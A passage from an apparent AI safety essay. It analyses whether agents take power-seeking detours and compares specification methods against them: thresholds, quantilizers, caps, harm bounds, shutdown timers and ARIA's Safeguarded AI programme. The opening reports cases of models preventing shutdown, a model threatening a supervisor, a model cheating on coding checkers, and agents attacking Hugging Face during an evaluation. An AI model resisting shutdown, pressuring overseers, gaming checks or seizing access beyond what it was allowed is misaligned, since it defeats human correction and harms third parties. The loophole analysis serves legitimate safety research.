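These results can't be used to count detours, because METR's definition of cheating includes any strategy the task disallows, so it could cover an agent that took forbidden computing power to do the work properly. METR treats systematic power-seeking as a separate and more worrying tendency. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the cheating, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice power-seeking. But METR's own tests focused on what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

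In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to learn how their work was scored. Access to another company's computers is a resource, but these agents seem to have wanted it because of the scoring.

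### Which of these cases does the argument predict?

| Case | Kind of behaviour | Predicted by the argument? | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models prevent a shutdown before finishing | removing a threat | yes | unclear priorities, or the belief that it is a puzzle |
| Claude 4 threatens a supervisor | removing a threat | only if the shutdown would frustrate a goal it has | fictional scenario |
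| Models let themselves be shut down after finishing | no detour | yes, if they have any reason to obey | they may simply follow instructions |
| Small models overshoot a target | none of the three | no | probably copying their own earlier actions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on coding tasks | exploiting the checker | no | the definition also covers other rule-breaking |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | exploiting the checker, with acquired access as a means | partly | the access served the check rather than the task |

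The evidence that agents remove threats is much stronger than the evidence that they acquire resources. Only the Hugging Face case involves acquiring anything useful, and a perfect checker would have taken away the apparent motive for doing so.

The other experiments gave the agents little reason to acquire resources. The maths problems in the shutdown tests were so easy that more computing power would hardly have raised the chance of solving them, and the BioBlue models already had unlimited resources. A model that took nothing extra in these conditions might still acquire resources for a task that it would probably fail without them.

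## Can a specification be written so that extra resources stop paying?

Engineers can write a specification under which a particular detour no longer helps, but no known method does this for every detour. Several proposals make the modest policy acceptable but leave the detour acceptable too. Others prevent only the detours that someone anticipated, or only the harms included in the model of the building.

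### Asking for enough instead of the most

A threshold objective requires the satisfaction probability to be at least a stated number *c*. In the orderly example, both the direct route (0.9412) and the detour to lock the panel first (0.9575) meet a threshold of 0.94. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot must sometimes take the detour. If it picks its route at random before setting off, it meets the threshold as long as it locks the panel at least 54 per cent of the time.

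So a threshold helps only if some modest policy meets it, which requires *c* to be no higher than $p_M$. The engineer has to know $p_M$, which depends on the building. If the risk rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent a step, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.927 and locking the panel first with probability 0.948. To meet the threshold of 0.94, which used to permit the direct route, the robot now has to lock the panel in at least 63 per cent of runs. At 3 per cent a step, even locking the panel first gives 0.938, so no policy meets the threshold and the specification doesn't determine what the robot should do. If its software then falls back on the policy most likely to succeed, the robot is a maximizer again.

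A very low threshold avoids this problem but permits bad work. With *c* at 0.5, a robot that fails to deliver the medicine half the time still meets the specification.

Even when the direct route meets the threshold, the robot has no reason to prefer it. A policy that maximizes the satisfaction probability meets every threshold that any policy can meet. So the robot could meet its threshold by handing the delivery to another machine that maximizes this probability, and that machine would lock the panel.

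### Choosing among the policies that pass

A natural addition is a second objective that ranks the acceptable policies. If the robot must choose, from the policies that succeed with probability at least 0.94, the one that tampers with the fewest fixtures on average, it goes straight to the ward.

A penalty λ for locking the panel has to exceed what the detour adds to the probability of success, which is 0.0163 on the three-step route but 0.134 on the ten-step route. With a threshold and a second objective, nobody has to choose λ, because the robot leaves the panel alone whenever the direct route meets the threshold, however much the detour would add. But the threshold also has to be adjusted for the route, since the direct policy succeeds with probability 0.817 on the ten-step route, below the 0.94 threshold.

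The second objective also has to measure the right thing. Suppose it counts steps instead of fixtures, and the robot can reach the ward in two steps by driving through an operating theatre during surgery. With the usual 2 per cent risk a step, this route succeeds with probability 0.9604. It meets the threshold and is the shortest, so the robot takes it. To prevent this, the hospital again has to work out which side effects it cares about.

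### Aiming for an exact value

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) goes further and drops maximization from the task. The agent receives one or more metrics, such as the number of items bought or the money spent, with no assumption that more is better. The user states a set of acceptable expected totals for these metrics, called an *aspiration*. In the paper's example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

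With a single metric, the aspiration can be a single number that the agent must hit on average. Overshooting is then as much a failure as falling short, whereas an agent with a threshold may overshoot by any amount.

Suppose a nurse wants an average of five boxes of gloves. The robot can walk to the store and take either four or eight boxes, so walking can produce any average from 4 to 8. It can also use the lift, which gets it to the store before closing time with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves it empty-handed. The lift can produce any average from 3 to 6. The algorithm then works like this:

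1. The robot picks an action whose range includes 5, such as the lift.
2. It notes that 5 lies two-thirds of the way from 3 to 6.
3. If it reaches the store, it aims two-thirds of the way from 4 to 8, at about 6.67 boxes. To get that average, it takes eight boxes with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3.
4. If the lift is late, the only possible total is 0, and the robot stops.

The average is 3/4 × 6.67, or 5. After a late lift, the robot doesn't look for gloves elsewhere, because the plan already allowed for the delay. Dima and colleagues prove that their version for several metrics always fulfils a feasible aspiration, provided the model is a finite MDP in which no state can recur. Including a step counter in the state is enough to guarantee that no state recurs.

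The robot could also have walked. This freedom to choose is the main safety benefit, because the designer can add criteria that favour cautious policies among the many that fulfil the same aspiration. The criteria could include how much a policy changes the surroundings, how unusual it is and how much power it leaves the robot with. If the robot instead chose among the acceptable policies at random, the risk of harm would depend on how many of them were harmful.

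An exact target suits a pass-or-fail task less well. Suppose the hospital asks for a delivery with probability exactly 0.94. The robot can go straight to the ward in 99.9 per cent of runs and stay in the store in the rest. Or it can lock the panel every time, then withhold the medicine in 1.8 per cent of the runs in which it could deliver it. The robot gains nothing from the extra reliability, but taking the detour still meets the target. Either way, the robot must sometimes fail on purpose, which few hospitals would want.

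Quantity targets have a different weakness, because they apply to averages. A robot told to use one key card per delivery on average may take ten cards in one run out of ten and none in the others. The engineer could instead demand exactly five boxes of gloves in every run, but that is again a pass-or-fail formula, and a robot that maximizes its chance of satisfying it has the same reason to keep counting as Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

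### Sampling from what people already do

A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted "base distribution" by their expected results and picks at random from the top share, *q*. The base distribution might come from records of how human operators drove the robot. Suppose they locked the panel in 1 per cent of deliveries and went straight to the ward in the rest, and that the panel-locking runs rank highest. With *q* at 10 per cent, those runs make up a tenth of the top share, so the robot locks the panel 10 per cent of the time. With *q* at 1 per cent, it locks the panel every time.

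A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Locking the panel still ranks higher than going direct, but this cap limits how likely the robot is to do it. The benefit also shrinks. With *q* at 10 per cent, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9428, hardly better than if it always went direct.

The guarantee also depends on whether the robot samples whole plans or single actions. Suppose one operator in ten turned towards the panel, and one in ten of those went on to lock it. A robot that samples whole plans from the top tenth locks the panel in 10 per cent of runs, as before. A robot could instead sample from the top tenth of actions at each step, ranking them by the best delivery they allow. Turning towards the panel then makes up the whole top tenth at the first step, and locking it does at the second, so the robot always locks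 the panel. Sampling whole plans avoids this, but a complex environment has far too many plans to rank.

The table shows how often each rule allows or requires the robot to lock the panel, at the original risk and at a slightly higher one. The quantilizer samples whole plans from the top 10 per cent.

| Rule | 2 per cent risk a step | 2.5 per cent risk a step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the chance of success | always | always |
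| At least 0.94 | anywhere from 0 to 100% | 63 to 100% |
| At least 0.94, then lock as few panels as possible | never | 63% |
| At least 0.95, then lock as few panels as possible | 54% | no policy passes |
| Exactly 0.94 | anywhere from 0 to 100% | 63 to 100% |
| Quantilizer | 10% | 10% |

The quantilizer's behaviour doesn't change with the risk, because it depends only on the operators' habits and on which route ranks higher. If the operators had locked the panel half the time, the same quantilizer would always lock it.

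### Limits inside the formula

An engineer can also leave the agent as a maximizer and forbid it to take more than a certain amount. Let *k* stand for "the robot has taken more than two key cards". The formula becomes

$$\neg(h \lor k)\;\mathsf{U}\;g$$

and a third card makes the run a failure. The wording matters. If *k* meant "the robot is holding more than two cards", the robot could use up two and go back for more.

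A robot with two cards that each work nine times out of ten gets through the door with probability 0.99. Suppose it could also fetch a screwdriver, which removes the lock 95 per cent of the time when the cards fail, but fetching it carries a 0.1 per cent risk of ruining the run. If the robot can take five cards, its failure rate is only 0.00001, so it should leave the screwdriver where it is. If it is limited to two cards, the screwdriver cuts the failure rate at the door from 0.01 to 0.0005, which is well worth the risk. Capping the cards therefore makes the screwdriver, which the cap doesn't cover, about a thousand times more valuable.

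Broader limits are harder to get around, and the Open Agency Architecture, a plan by David Dalrymple (davidad), includes several. People and AI systems would build a formal model of the world and specify what must not happen in it. They would then train a policy inside the model and prove that it satisfies those constraints. In the real world, the policy would commission narrow agents for small tasks.

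In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie list the limits that these agents would ideally have besides a time limit. One limit confines an agent to part of the environment. A robot that may enter only the corridor and the ward can't lock a panel in the porters' office, but it could ask another robot to do it. Another limit requires several policies to agree before anything happens, as aircraft do with triple backup systems. This protects against a fault in one policy, but if they all maximize the chance of satisfying the same formula in the same model, they will all choose to lock the panel.

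Kolly and Segerie also mention respecting the boundaries of existing entities. That might rule out shutting the orderly in a side room, and perhaps locking his panel, if someone can define in the model what belongs to whom.

The engineer could reverse the cap by listing what the robot may change, such as its own position and the position of the medicine. This would cover the screwdriver, the panel and the side room at once, provided the model records them. It would also stop the robot from opening a door, so the engineer would have to add exceptions, any of which the robot could use in a detour. As with non-conflicting controllers, the protection covers only what someone has written down.

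### Comparing the agent with one that does nothing

Instead of limiting what an agent takes, a specification can limit the harm it does. This is the approach of Safeguarded AI, a later programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British agency that funds research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In symbols, it requires

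$$P(\text{harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing}) \le \varepsilon$$

with the same chance events in both cases.

Suppose the orderly's panel can also stop a patient hoist. Over 1,000 possible shifts, someone gets hurt in 10 if the robot does nothing and in 30 if it locks the panel. If the 10 shifts are among the 30, the robot causes harm in 20, or 2 per cent. But if locking the panel prevents all 10 injuries and causes 30 others, it causes harm in 30, or 3 per cent. The net increase is 2 percentage points in both cases. The bound is stricter than a limit on the net increase, because the robot can't offset an injury to one patient by sparing another.

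The robot still gains from the detour under the bound, which excludes only policies that do too much harm and leaves the robot to pick the best of the rest. If locking the panel causes harm 2 per cent of the time and ε is 1 per cent, a robot that maximizes its chance of delivery will lock the panel in half its runs, which brings the probability of harm up to the limit. If the panel only switches off robots, locking it may harm nobody, and the robot can do it in every run. The robot can also collect every key card in the store, unless the definition of harm covers the other robots' late deliveries.

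The baseline of "doing nothing" can mean several things. Suppose the robot has replaced a porter who delivered the medicine 99 per cent of the time, and that a missed delivery harms the patient. If doing nothing means that the robot stands idle, the patient would have gone without the medicine anyway, so a failed delivery never counts as harm. If it means that the hospital never installed the robot, the porter would usually have delivered the medicine. The direct route then causes harm in about 5.8 per cent of runs, and a detour to lock the panel first reduces this to 4.2 per cent. With ε at 5 per cent and a panel that only switches off robots, the direct route violates the bound and the detour meets it, so the safety condition itself requires the detour.

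It also matters what the robot's actions are compared with. If a robot is holding up a patient, doing nothing from this moment on might mean letting go, and almost anything else it does looks harmless by comparison.

A proof that a policy meets the bound applies to a mathematical model of the hospital. Dalrymple calls such models the "root of trust" for the system's certification and wants teams of people to audit them. If the model leaves out the connection between the panel and the hoist, the computed harm from locking the panel is zero, and the proof is valid but misleading.

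The programme has some defences against this. Its models can include several possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof then has to hold for the worst of them. If the engineers aren't sure whether the panel controls the hoist, they can include both possibilities, and the bound has to hold even if it does. Kolly and Segerie point out that this doesn't help with facts that nobody has considered. Dalrymple also proposes comparing incoming data with the model while the system runs, and switching to a more cautious backup policy when the main policy can't be verified as safe. That helps if the mismatch shows up in the data before anyone is hurt.

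Dalrymple is optimistic about finding coarse conditions that keep people safe for a few weeks, which is a much weaker claim than having written down everything people care about. In his analogy, reported by Kolly and Segerie, you can protect someone's hearing from loud music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. The guarantees for trained policies in the original ARIA plan also have a finite horizon, so they might not cover harm that appears only after step T, such as harm that results from the fridge robot draining the theatre's backup supply.

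### Making the agent switch itself off

In the Open Agency Architecture, the reward gives an agent a reason to stop, which a temporal-logic formula alone doesn't. Kolly and Segerie describe reward functions that turn negative after a set time unless the agent has moved gracefully into a shutdown state. The time limit might be a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents. After the shutdown, people can inspect the result and restart the system if they don't like the result.

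Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a delivery and loses 10 points if it is still running at step T. If switching itself off takes one step and always works, staying on for the last step earns at most 1 point and loses 10 points. The best policy therefore switches the robot off in time, whatever has happened before.

Little changes before T. The robot needs six steps to lock the panel, walk to the ward and switch off, so it still locks the panel first whenever T allows that many steps. The timer also doesn't replace an off switch that people can use, because the robot still has the same reason to prevent an early stop.

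A large penalty can even create new detours. If the robot's own shutdown command fails 1 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.1 points, which is more than the 0.0588 points it could gain by making the delivery certain. The robot should then use its spare steps to make sure it is off by step T, for example by having another machine cut its power. Such precautions become more valuable as the penalty grows.

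The timer applies only to the agent that has it. If starting a second program that has no timer would make the delivery more likely, the reward does not discourage the robot from starting it. Other agents with longer-term goals can also offer the robot a trade. For example, a patrol robot might hold the ward door open now if the delivery robot permanently disables the orderly's panel.

Training might also fail to produce an agent that cares only about the period before T. Kolly and Segerie list success at this as one of the hypotheses on which the whole plan depends.

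To address the reason to resist an early shutdown, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that agents be trained to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer delivering the medicine in ten steps to not delivering it in ten steps, but has no preference between a ten-step run and one that somebody cuts short after two.

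In the orderly example, if every run lasts until T unless the orderly ends it, and a breakdown leaves the robot stuck but switched on, an agent that ignores its chances of a longer or shorter run will compare the two routes as if the orderly's decisions were fixed. In full-length runs, only breakdowns can stop the delivery. The direct route then succeeds with probability about 0.997 and the detour with about 0.995, because the detour gives the robot two more steps in which to break down. The agent therefore goes straight to the ward and leaves the panel alone. This is the only rule here that makes the detour look worse without mentioning the panel. It doesn't discourage the robot from collecting extra key cards, because they improve its chances in runs of the same length.

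### What has been tried

There is little evidence from trained agents. Thornley and colleagues designed their proposal for training, with a purpose-built reward function. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues plans with a known model and doesn't learn, although they write that adapting it to learning would be straightforward. Two other documents contain plans but no results. A description of the wider project, *SatisfIA*, covers planned simulations in small test environments such as the AI safety gridworlds. Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* describes planned non-optimizing versions of standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, with later tests in applications such as autonomous vehicles.

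ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme could have provided a large test. Under the original plan, one organisation was to receive £18 million for machine-learning work to train policies with provable safety guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the selection shortly before applications closed because several AI models in a row had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway.

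In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went instead to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs about them. A further reason she gives for the new direction is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

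Specifications in the new thesis still include probabilistic temporal-logic claims and the comparison with doing nothing. Ammann also still describes control systems in which engineers would certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But the programme has cancelled the part of its own work that would have trained such controllers.

Dalrymple argues in the interview that AI systems would find a proof checker's feedback much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Proof checking would help against agents that pass a test without doing the work. It wouldn't affect the hospital robot's detour, because a robot proved to deliver the medicine with probability at least 0.95 would still be one that locks the panel.

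A first experiment could be much smaller. In the modified version of ZoneEnv proposed earlier, where one zone ends the risk of shutdown, an agent succeeds with probability 0.779 if it goes straight to the target and 0.951 if it visits that zone first. An agent trained to succeed at least 75 per cent of the time and, subject to that, to visit the zone as rarely as possible should go straight to the target. If the required success rate is raised to 90 per cent, the agent should visit the zone in about 70 per cent of runs. Large departures from these rates would show that training had not produced the rule the engineer wrote down.
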